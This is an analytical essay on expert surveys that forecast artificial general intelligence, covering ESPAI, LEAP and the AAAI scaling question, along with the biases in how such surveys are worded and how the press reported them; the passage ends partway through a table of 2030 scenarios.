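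Expertise may not reduce overconfidence much. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, to estimate ranges for quantities about both the industry and the university. On its own subject, each group gave ranges with midpoints closer to the truth, but the ranges were also narrower, so experts were about as overconfident as novices. If the same holds for AI researchers, their central date for AGI could be more accurate than a layperson's, but their stated uncertainty would deserve no more trust.

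None of this settles which format gives better forecasts. The closest test of ESPAI's two formats is *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the dollar–ruble exchange rate, using fixed probabilities for some questions and fixed ranges of values for others. People's accuracy in the first forecasting survey correlated with their accuracy in the last at 0.58 under fixed probabilities and 0.26 under fixed values. Fixed probabilities are therefore better for identifying skilled forecasters, but this doesn't show that they produce more accurate forecasts, and the two formats used different scoring rules. Some participants also entered their fixed-probability answers in an impossible order. In an older laboratory comparison from decision analysis, fixed values had a slight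 advantage in both accuracy and speed.

### Splitting probability over the options on offer

When people are asked for the chance that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week, their answers lean towards one half, because the question has two outcomes. When they are asked for the chance that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, their answers lean towards one seventh. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. People seem to start from an even split over the options the question sets out and then adjust too little. In their five studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading decision analysts still showed it.

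ESPAI's fixed-years question about HLMI asks for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, which divides the future into four periods. An even split across them would give cumulative chances of 25%, 50% and 75%. The median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. Partition dependence, the pull towards an even split, would have raised these numbers and made the dates earlier. But the fixed-years group gave later dates, so partition dependence cannot have caused the format gap and may be hiding part of it. It also cannot explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because 20 years was the middle option in both questions and the pull at that horizon should have been the same.

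Changing the list of years would show how strong the pull is. One group could see 5, 10 and 20 years and another 20, 40 and 80. Both would give a chance for 20 years, but the even split is 75% by then under the first list and 25% under the second. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the first group says 40% and the second 30%. If each answer is a weighted average of the even split and what people believe, a 50-point difference in the even split has moved answers by 10 points, so its weight is 0.2. The underlying belief *b* then satisfies

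0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × *b* = 40%,

which gives about 31%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* builds on a similar model, a sum of real support for an event and a prior belief in equal shares, and uses it to look for ways of reducing the bias.

The effect is more worrying when a survey lists several outcomes. In the 2016 edition, Grace and colleagues had respondents divide their probability among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median was 10% for "bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The effect pulls answers toward an even split, which here is 20% each, so part of that 5% may come from listing extinction separately. Merging the two bad outcomes into one option would probably lower their total. LEAP's panel divides its probability among a short list of AI scenarios, so its answers are open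 to the same bias.

### Earlier answers, numbers on the page and low effort

People also carry numbers over from one question to the next. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) studies experts who fill in a form without an interviewer, as ESPAI's respondents do. It treats a stated probability as a weighted average of the expert's real belief, the even split, and two anchors from answers to earlier questions.

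Their model limits how far carryover can lower an answer. It treats the answer as a weighted average of numbers that are zero or more, so the answer cannot be smaller than the respondent's belief multiplied by its weight. If the occupation group privately agreed with the task group that the chance by 2043 was 30%, and carryover lowered their answer to 2%, then the weight on their own belief was at most 7%. The average answers, 35% and 12%, allow a weight of up to about a third. In either case, respondents would have mostly ignored their own beliefs, which would be a surprisingly large anchoring effect among specialists.

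Question order can matter for a more defensible reason, which is that earlier answers limit what a respondent can consistently say later. Someone who has just given even odds of automating AI researchers by 2100 cannot consistently give even odds of automating *every* occupation by 2060. Respondents in the HLMI group did not first have to give a date for a hard case, so no earlier answer kept them from giving an early date. On this account, asking about specific occupations first makes respondents notice a difficulty that they can overlook when answering the HLMI question. Randomizing the order could not show which order produces the more considered answer.

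Numbers can influence people's estimates even when they are obviously irrelevant. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of UN members that are African countries. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. The numbers in ESPAI's questions are not random, so respondents have more reason to treat them as informative. A question asking for the year when HLMI will be 90% likely suggests that HLMI will be nearly certain by some reasonable date. Respondents who doubt this have to write something like "2,000 years", which many people would be reluctant to do. This would make the fixed-probabilities dates earlier, which fits the data.

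A survey could test this idea by giving half of the fixed-probabilities group 5%, 25% and 50% instead of 10%, 50% and 90%. If people enter a near, a middle and a distant year regardless of the percentages, that half will give a later date for 50%, because it is now the last blank. If the date doesn't change, anchoring on the percentages is not the explanation.

Survey researchers call it satisficing when people save effort by giving an answer that is just good enough. Its signs are round numbers, answers of 50%, and extremes chosen without much thought. Some of these signs appear in ESPAI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much AI progress would have been lost if inputs such as funding had been halved. Far more people than they expected answered 0% or 100%, and they suspected that some had misunderstood the question. The median answers about HLMI are also all multiples of five, though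 careful people round too.

Satisficing strengthens the other effects, because people who improvise an answer rely more on whatever the question supplies, but it does not by itself predict earlier or later dates. The gap between the formats should therefore be smaller among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject. ESPAI already asks respondents how much they have thought about it, so this can be checked without a new survey. If the gap were just as wide among those who had thought about it most, that would be strong evidence against low effort as the cause.

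### Household inflation surveys

Central banks face a similar problem when they ask households how fast prices will rise. They run far more wording experiments than AI researchers do, and they learn the actual inflation rate a year later.

Pavlova (2024), in *Framing Effects in Consumer Expectations Surveys*, reports an experiment on about 4,000 people in the German central bank's household panel in September 2020. Each person got one of four versions of a question about the next twelve months. The question asked about either "the inflation rate" or "prices in general", and people either assigned probabilities to a list of bands, such as 2% to 4%, or gave the lowest, highest and most likely figures. The table gives the average expected inflation, followed by the average uncertainty (the standard deviation of each person's implied forecast, in percentage points).

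| Format | "Inflation rate" | "Prices in general" |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for preset bands | 2.1% (uncertainty 1.8) | 3.5% (uncertainty 2.1) |
| Lowest, highest and most likely figure | 4.3% (uncertainty 0.9) | 5.5% (uncertainty 1.3) |

Expected inflation in the highest group is more than two and a half times that in the lowest. The wording alone raised the average by 1.4 points, the format alone by 2.2, and both together by 3.4, so the two effects roughly add up. Asking for a lowest and highest figure also halved the stated uncertainty under the "inflation rate" wording, as one would expect from Hansson and colleagues' work on ranges. The bands themselves may partly explain the lower averages in the band format. They ran down to inflation below −12%, and an even split over bands on both sides of zero pulls the average towards zero.

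The experiment bears on whether AI researchers' training protects them from framing. The change of format moved college-educated respondents about two points less than others, so education seems to reduce the format effect a good deal. Education made no clear difference to the effect of the wording. So a researcher who is comfortable with probabilities could be fairly resistant to ESPAI's change of format and still read "occupation" differently from "task".

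Pavlova also asked people what had come to mind as they answered. Under every wording, more than 40% had been thinking of particular prices, such as food and gasoline. A similar question would be very useful in ESPAI, where the main dispute is over what respondents pictured when they read "occupation", such as adoption or physical work. It would take a few seconds to answer, and everyone could be asked it after giving their FAOL date.

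German consumer prices rose by about 4% over the following year, so the group that gave the lowest, highest and most likely "inflation rate" came closest. This was partly luck, because inflation was near zero when people answered and the rise surprised many professionals. In a typical year of the 2010s, when prices rose by 1% or 2%, the group with the lowest average would have come closest. Economists can repeat this comparison every year until luck averages out, but AGI will arrive at most once, so we could not tell which ESPAI format was better even if we knew the actual date. We could learn that only by asking many shorter-range questions in both formats.

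### What specialists in expert elicitation do

Expert elicitation, getting probability judgments from specialists by a structured procedure, has developed partly in response to these problems. The OECD needed such a procedure for a project in which computer scientists rate what current AI can do, often by going through tests written for people. Baret, Révai and colleagues list the main protocols in their account of its methods. The simplest is a one-shot survey whose answers the analysts average with equal weights, and ESPAI is essentially this kind of survey.

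The more elaborate protocols add either testing or discussion. In the classical method, experts first answer questions whose answers the organizers can check, and those who do well get more weight in the average. This addresses overconfidence, but the organizers have to find test questions that predict skill at the main one. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own, for as many rounds as needed. Other protocols bring the experts together with a facilitator. Discussion helps most when people have understood the question differently, but it can also lead groups to extreme or overconfident views.

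The OECD team settled on a modified Delphi method, in which experts completed a survey, met online for three hours, and could then change their ratings. None of them changed their ratings, but during the meetings they often said how they would revise their judgment now that they understood the task better, so the team had to combine the numbers with a record of the discussion. This is fairly direct evidence that AI specialists misread questions about AI capabilities and notice their mistakes when they can discuss the questions. It also shows a limit of the procedure, since the ratings didn't reflect the experts' improved understanding.

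Another approach is to let experts set their own range instead of giving them a percentage in advance. In a four-step procedure that *How To Survey Confidence* describes, they give a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident by 11.9 points but much better than the 39% and 57% in Soll and Klayman's experiment. For AGI, a researcher might name 2030, 2070 and a best guess of 2045, and then put 70% on the range, without having to decide what a 90% chance of HLMI feels like.

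Statistical correction looks less promising. The blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes the psychologist Jon Baron, who sums up the research on ranges as showing that "No mathematical method of fixing it will work consistently", though some psychological manipulations might help a lot. The model-based corrections for partition dependence are a partial exception because they remove one known bias whose size an experiment can measure, but no formula can recover what a respondent took "occupation" to mean.

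Structured procedures also take more of each expert's time. The OECD relied on a core group of 10 to 15 experts, while ESPAI asks thousands of people for a few minutes each. The two approaches can be combined by having a small group discuss the draft questions before the survey team rewrites them and sends them out. AI Impacts did something like this when it developed the 2016 questions through interviews with machine-learning researchers. Rewriting the questions now would break the comparison with earlier editions unless a random half of respondents still got the old wording, as happened with the 2023 question on safety research.

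## Different definitions and different questions across surveys

Outside ESPAI, most of the evidence on how the definition of AGI affects its forecast date comes from comparing separate surveys. Different teams asked different people about different milestones in different years, so a gap between two surveys' forecasts has many possible causes.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012. The median reply gave a 50% chance that by 2040 AI could do most professions at the level of a typical person, a definition that ESPAI later tightened. The 170 respondents were highly cited AI authors, members of the Greek AI association, and attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI and of two meetings on AGI. More than 40% of the replies came from the AGI meetings, whose attendees gave the earliest dates. In the invitation, Müller and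 Bostrom urged people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They also announced that the results would go into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and this may have put off the skeptics they hoped to reach.

For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) approached randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and got 164 complete responses. They asked when AI could feasibly do 50%, 90% and 99% of "human tasks" at or above the level of a typical human, without using the term AGI. They defined human tasks as all the tasks that people currently do for pay.

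*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that AI Impacts considers hard to compare with its own. The researchers wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS and received 289 usable forecasts of "human-level machine intelligence". They defined this as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task.

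| Survey, year of answers | What machines must do | Standard to meet | Must cost less? | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | Most professions | As good as a typical human | No | 2040 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | As good as a typical human | No | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | As good as a typical human | No | 2068 |
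| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median paid person | No | 2060 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes | 2047 |

### Similar milestones, 17 years apart

The 90% milestones in the 2018 and 2019 surveys are nearly the same, but their dates are 2043 and 2060, respectively. The surveys also differed in many ways besides wording.

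The question format probably explains more than half of it. All of Gruetzemacher's respondents saw probabilities and supplied years, which is the format that gives earlier dates in ESPAI. Only about half of Zhang's did. Zhang's team found the same format effect in its own data, with a regression coefficient of −0.57 on the logarithm of the wait. Since e^−0.57 is about 0.57, people who saw probabilities gave waits 57% as long as people who saw years, which is 43% shorter. (The paper gives "57% shorter", which treats the coefficient as a percentage.)

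Combining the two question formats gave a wait of 41 years in 2019. If the formats' separate waits fall on either side of that figure in a ratio of 0.57, they are roughly 31 and 54 years. The 31 is comparable to Gruetzemacher's 25, so the format may account for ten of the 16 years' difference in waits. This is a rough estimate, and Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their regression findings remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran, but the effect has the same direction as in every ESPAI edition.

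Several factors could explain the remaining six years. More than a quarter of Gruetzemacher's complete answers came from a meeting on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference, and its attendees gave earlier dates than the other respondents. Matching a typical human is also easier than beating someone who does the task for a living. Finally, the 2018 respondents had just given median estimates that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks and would be able to do 60% within ten years, which may have made 90% seem near. The two datasets can't separate these explanations because the surveys differed in all three ways at once.

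Forecasts can differ greatly between groups even when the question stays the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey in which Toby Walsh asked three groups the same question about HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2065 among authors at AI conferences, 2061 among robotics experts, and 2039 among readers of an article about a poker-playing program.

Comparisons between surveys are more useful when the dates move in the opposite direction from what the change in definition would predict. In 2016, ESPAI asked when certain narrow milestones would be feasible. The 2019 survey by Zhang et al. asked when someone would achieve them and make the result public, which cannot happen before they are feasible. Yet the date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, so the stricter wording cannot explain the change. Only about 36 people made a forecast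 for each milestone, but a 25-year move is hard to dismiss when the stricter wording should have produced later dates.

Zhang's definition of human-level AI was easier to meet than ESPAI's, since it left out cost and allowed machines to fail at nearly a tenth of tasks, so it should have produced an earlier date. But when the team analyzed both surveys by the same method, ESPAI's 2016 survey gave 2058 and Zhang's 2019 survey gave 2060. Either researchers had become a little more pessimistic in those three years, or they took little notice of the difference between "every task" and "more than 90%".

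### What each part of a definition does

There is good evidence on how the share of tasks affects forecasts, because Gruetzemacher's respondents answered for each percentage. Their median wait for an even chance of reaching the milestone was 10 years for half of human tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. Getting from 90% to 99% would therefore take as long as reaching 90%. Each tenfold reduction in the remaining tasks would take between 21 and 25 years. If that pattern continued, only one task in a thousand would remain around 2093, and "every task" would come later still. Fifteen respondents gave waits of more than 5,000 years for the 99% milestone, which the team read as "never", compared with five for the 50% milestone.

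Gruetzemacher's respondents saw the percentages in ascending order, which may have encouraged them to space out their answers. ESPAI's 2016 respondents were asked about AI that could do "every task" and put it 45 years away, much sooner than Gruetzemacher's respondents expected AI that could do 99% of tasks. ESPAI's respondents probably read "every" as "nearly every", whereas a percentage makes people think about the remaining tasks.

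Definitions based on a percentage of tasks have their own problem, because someone has to decide what counts as one task. Gruetzemacher's definition counts each unique task once. In an economy with 1,000 kinds of paid task, 100 kinds of cleaning, building and caring could take up half of all working hours. Machines that could do the other 900 would meet the 90% threshold while people still did half the work.

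None of the definitions in the table excludes manual labor, but "most professions" and "90% of tasks" could be met while machines still can't do much of it. A researcher who expects software to advance much faster than robots should therefore give an earlier date in Müller and Bostrom's survey than in ESPAI.

The surveys compare machines with humans but don't always specify which humans. Few typical humans can remove an appendix, so read literally, a machine could match the typical human at surgery without being able to operate. Müller and Bostrom's respondents presumably pictured a typical surgeon. Zhang's wording removes this ambiguity by specifying the median person who is paid to do the task. ESPAI's "human workers" could mean the average worker or the best one, and in work such as mathematical research, machines could reach those two levels years apart.

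ESPAI's cost condition can only delay the date. The condition is also hard to apply because wages differ so much between countries. A warehouse robot that is cheaper than workers in Denver may cost many times as much as a worker in Dhaka, and respondents have to decide for themselves which workers to compare it with.

The word "general" in AGI suggests one system that can do many things, but most of these definitions accept a collection of specialized ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared the two by asking when AI would be able to do 90% of tasks. The median forecast was 25 years for many systems working collectively and 32.5 years for a single broadly capable system. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years.

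### Asking the same people again

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016 and asked them to forecast again using its original wording. Keeping the same people and definition removes the main weaknesses of comparisons between surveys. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave usable forecasts that the team could match to their earlier ones. The year by which their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076.

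A delay of 14 years sounds like a large loss of confidence, but the team did not find it statistically significant, and simple arithmetic shows why. Judging by the standard errors that Zhang's team reports, individual waits in its main sample typically differed from the average by a factor of about five. Suppose that a person's two answers, given three years apart, are moderately correlated (0.5), so that the change between them varies by about the same factor. Averaging over 49 people divides this spread by √49 = 7 on a logarithmic scale. The 95% margin of error is then

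5^(1.96/7) ≈ 1.6,

so chance alone could make the average wait up to 1.6 times longer or shorter.

In 2016 the panel predicted a wait of 46 years. If opinions had not changed, the predicted wait would have been 43 years by 2019. It was 57 years, about 1.3 times as long, but this difference is well within the margin of error. Under the same assumptions, the team would have needed about 250 matched respondents, or 71% of everyone who took part in 2016, for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size. A panel meant to track opinion over years therefore has to start with far more people than it needs at the end.

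The panel also does not show that opinions stayed the same. These 49 people's answers are compatible with both a true delay of 14 years and no change.

### A survey about a method

AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research found that 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Many people now quote this result alongside the dates from ESPAI, although it contains no date. AAAI published a brief summary of the answers on each topic, and the summary's phrase about scaling is the closest we have to the AGI question's exact wording.

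Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers to write the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Rossi also wanted the opinion of the whole AAAI community, so the association ran a survey on the report's 17 topics, which drew 475 respondents. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students. By region, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. AAAI doesn't report how many people it invited, so the response rate is unknown. The survey was open about its subject, whereas AI Impacts hid the topic in its ESPAI invitations and paid people to answer, to avoid hearing mainly from those with strong opinions on AGI.

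The 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). About 160 people must have answered the ethics questions, because nearly all the shares AAAI reports for that topic, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, are multiples of 1/160. If between 31% and 55% of the sample answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of between 147 and 261 people. Because they picked the subject themselves, they may have been either more or less skeptical of AGI than the rest of the sample.

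AAAI reports the result without a shared definition of AGI, and IBM's *Beyond big models* quotes Rossi as warning that "Different people mean different things when they talk about AGI". One respondent may have pictured a system that matches an office worker and another a system that can do everything a human can. Respondents may also have meant different probabilities by "unlikely", such as 3% or 35%.

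Even at face value, the result does not contradict a forecast of AGI by 2047. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by then, and thinks that if scaling fails, some new method has a 37.5% chance of doing so. The total is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.50,

or even odds by 2047. This researcher would belong to AAAI's 76% and also agree exactly with ESPAI's headline date. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible would also have answered "very unlikely", and so would someone who expects a breakthrough next year. The question measures confidence in a method, and it tells us about timing only if we also know how soon respondents expect other methods to arrive.

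### From "current AI approaches" to a "dead end"

Most readers saw AAAI's own phrase with an interpretation attached. Fortune (2025) kept the wording nearly unchanged, but placed the result after a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that nobody would reach human-level AI by just scaling up LLMs (large language models, the technology behind chatbots). The article added that a majority of academics seemed to back LeCun's view. TechSpot changed "approaches" to "models" and described scaling as adding more computing power and data. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, refers to "language models", while the article's text refers to "existing AI systems".

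Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of the 475 respondents judged scaling up LLMs unlikely to achieve AGI, although the survey had asked about "current AI approaches". It also called the respondents industry experts, though two thirds were academics, and supplied its own definition of AGI as the point where machines learn as effectively as humans or better. Gizmodo attributed the finding to a "panel of hundreds", which combines the report's 24 authors with the survey respondents.

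Replacing "current AI approaches" with "large language models" is less misleading than it seems. Language models are one of the current approaches, so anyone who thinks that scaling all of them will fail should also think that scaling language models will fail. But the original wording also covers systems that learn from video or control robots, and readers of the press reports would not know that respondents had doubts about those too.

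Calling scaling a "dead end" is the more serious distortion, because it changes the experts' judgment. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* quotes the question correctly but concludes that experts widely see scaling as a dead end. Many of the 76% may expect large neural networks to be a central component of AGI and think only that something else is needed as well. A company might also reasonably keep investing if it believed it had a 20% chance of success, which is a fair reading of "unlikely".

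Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* combined two questions from the AAAI survey. It reported that AAAI asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence, and that most members answered that AI would need a heavy dose of symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. That answer comes from the questions on reasoning, where 61.8% of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The question comes from a different topic, scaling, which a different subset of people may have answered, and its wording was not "neural networks alone".

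### What "current approaches" means in late 2026

The meaning of "current" depends on when someone reads it, and AI methods have changed quickly. Even in early 2025, it was unclear what counted as scaling. Landymore described test-time compute, in which a model uses more computing power on a problem before it answers, as a cheaper alternative to scaling. Another reader could just as well call it scaling, since it uses more computing power to get better answers.

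Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organize the AAAI report, told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, which represent concepts inefficiently and so need vast amounts of data. By this broad description, a system with more reasoning time or better training data would not count as a new approach. Scientific American, by contrast, counts Python code as symbolic, so a language model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is already a hybrid of neural and symbolic AI.

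The strongest systems of late 2026 are hybrids in this sense. They are still built on large neural networks, but developers also train them by reinforcement learning on hard problems, and the systems reason at length, run code, check their work with formal tools and divide tasks among many agents. If a respondent in early 2025 took "scaling up current approaches" to mean training larger models on more text, developers have since moved beyond the approach that respondent doubted. If the respondent meant large neural networks with any later improvements, the prediction is still open but looks weaker than it did then. Live Science wrote in 2025 that models appeared to stagnate and that a rumored GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and its successors, and progress has been fast.

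Repeating AAAI's question word for word would not show whether opinion had changed, because respondents would be judging different technology. A more reusable version would specify methods as of a fixed date, such as those in the best systems available in December 2026, and ask for the probability that more computing power and data, with no new methods, would produce a defined milestone by 2035.

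### Measurable definitions

Defining AGI is the hard part of asking experts about it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term is too contested to guide research, and they list an "Illusion of Consensus" among six traps that the term makes worse. A survey can create the same illusion, since the 76% of respondents who agree on a statement about "AGI" may mean different things by the term.

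Some researchers have tried to make AGI measurable. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed grading AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A system reaches the "competent" level of AGI when it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, they split cognition into ten abilities, such as memory and reasoning. They scored AI systems on each ability and combined the scores into a single percentage.

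Both proposals leave out physical work and cost, so they should give earlier dates than ESPAI's HLMI. They also measure something different from the shares of tasks in the 2018 and 2019 surveys. Nobody keeps a complete list of the tasks that people do for pay, so we cannot check whether the 2018 median estimate of 21.5% was right. A test score is easier to check, but a system could score 100% on a set of cognitive tests and still be unable to run a payroll department for a month without supervision.

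None of the surveys in this section uses either proposal. Most predate the proposals, and ESPAI keeps its 2016 definitions so that its editions stay comparable. Giving a measurable definition to a random half of respondents would preserve that comparison and directly show how much the definition changes the answers, which we can only guess at from the surveys of 2012 to 2019.

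## A repeated expert panel and its AGI question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks a more exact AGI question than earlier surveys did, setting thresholds for what an AI system must do and what it may cost. LEAP also surveys the same people every month, which makes it easier to tell a change of opinion from a change of respondents. However, its panelists forecast when most members of a future panel will agree that AGI has arrived, rather than when it will arrive.

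### Who answers, and how often

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the panel, known as LEAP, and reports its first three surveys, or waves. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one wave, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The combined expert figures weight the four groups equally. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. ESPAI goes only to authors at AI research venues, so LEAP's experts are a much broader group, and many of them have never trained a model.

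The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run a wave about every month for at least three years. Each wave has five or six questions. Panelists see background information and past figures before they answer, and they write out their reasons. Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves. All this should reduce the low-effort answers that affect one-off surveys. However, Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the same background makes their answers less independent, so their errors are more likely to be in the same direction.

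LEAP also pays prizes for accuracy. For a yes-or-no event it uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Someone who said 80% for an event that occurred gets a penalty of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who said 50% gets 0.25. Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. ESPAI instead pays people for taking part, regardless of their answers.

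### Questions that a later panel settles

Awarding a prize for accuracy requires an outcome to compare the forecast with. For many LEAP questions, someone else will publish that outcome, such as the number of jobs in a set of occupations. No statistical office will report whether AGI exists, so for cases like this LEAP uses panel-judged questions, in which panelists vote later and their vote becomes the answer.

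Asking only about measurable events can also miss what matters. In Wave 5, LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert, and the institute's summary described superforecasters as the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them had also written that such a win would mean little. The test compares new AI systems with a human baseline from 2024 and includes many questions about weather and financial data, which favor machines. Good Judgment supplies LEAP's superforecasters and sells their forecasts, so it has an interest in playing down AI's progress. Still, readers can easily check its complaint, because the full LEAP report included the caveats and the summary omitted them.

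A vote can address what people care about, but panelists may recognize AGI years after it appears or declare it too early. Forecasters may also vote on their own forecasts, which gives them a small incentive to vote the way they predicted. LEAP intends to counter this with a payment rule that rewards honest votes by comparing each person's answer with the others'. Murphy and colleagues say the institute is still testing which rule works best.

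The prizes are a much weaker incentive for forecasts about distant dates. The experts the institute first set out to invite were 40 years old on average, so a typical one would be about 115 in 2100. It is also unknown whether the panel will still exist by then, or who will be on it.

### AGI by 2050, if the panel ever agrees

Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, supposing that it does. As the Forecasting Research Institute reports the question, AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

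- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This definition is looser than ESPAI's HLMI in some ways. It leaves out physical work and lets the system fail at a tenth of each job's tasks. If a tax adviser costs $60 an hour, a system that costs $300 for the same work still qualifies, whereas HLMI would have to cost less than $60. The definition is stricter in other ways, because a single system has to do all of this, be on sale, and beat a professional who is already better than nine tenths of the field. The 90% threshold applies within each occupation, whereas in the 2018 survey machines could reach 90% of tasks and still be useless in whole lines of work. One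 occupation that is hard to automate, such as psychotherapy, could therefore delay the date when the definition is met.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

2050 is the halfway point only among futures in which the panel agrees this century. The overall chance of agreement by a given year is therefore the conditional chance multiplied by 80%.

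| By the year | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. The conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so if it rises steadily between those dates, it reaches 62.5% around 2057. A headline like "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore puts the even-odds date about seven years too early. The remaining 20% covers futures in which AGI never arrives, in which it arrives after 2100, and in which it exists but most panelists will not call it AGI.

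These overall figures are approximate, because the product of two medians is not usually the median of the products. For example, three panelists might put the chance that a majority will ever agree at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it happens by 2050, if it happens at all, at 90%, 30% and 50%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the panelists' own overall chances are 85.5%, 24% and 20%, with a median of 24%. If the second set of answers were instead 50%, 90% and 30%, the medians would be the same, but the median overall chance would be 47.5%. The multiplication is exact if everyone ranks the same on both questions, so that whoever thinks AGI most likely also expects it soonest. Something close to that is plausible for LEAP, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

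ESPAI's 2047 is an unconditional date, so it should be compared with LEAP's 2057, not its 2050. LEAP's panelists therefore gave a later date than ESPAI's researchers, even though their milestone does not include physical work and they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The stricter parts of LEAP's definition, the economists and policy specialists on its panel, or the need for a majority to agree may explain this. The question format probably does not, because panelists seem to have named years for set probabilities, and that format draws earlier dates in ESPAI.

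A footnote in the same post defines the milestone as the first year in which some AI product on the market beats the best people at "the vast majority" of work tasks that are not physical. This definition sets a higher bar for quality (the best human instead of the 90th percentile), is vaguer about breadth, and omits cost. It also omits the vote, which would make 2050 a date for AGI itself. The main text probably gives the survey's wording, since its thresholds are exact, and the footnote is probably a loose summary. Pairing the footnote's definition with the 2050 date would describe a different forecast from the one in the main text.

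### The 23% that was not a probability

The institute had already had problems with a panel-judged question in Wave 1, in the summer of 2025. Panelists read more than two pages describing three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. The table gives part of these descriptions.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an expert 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better |
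| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | A Pulitzer-caliber novel |
| Robots at home | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, anywhere in the world |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Quick but incremental advances | Years of work in days, weeks or months |

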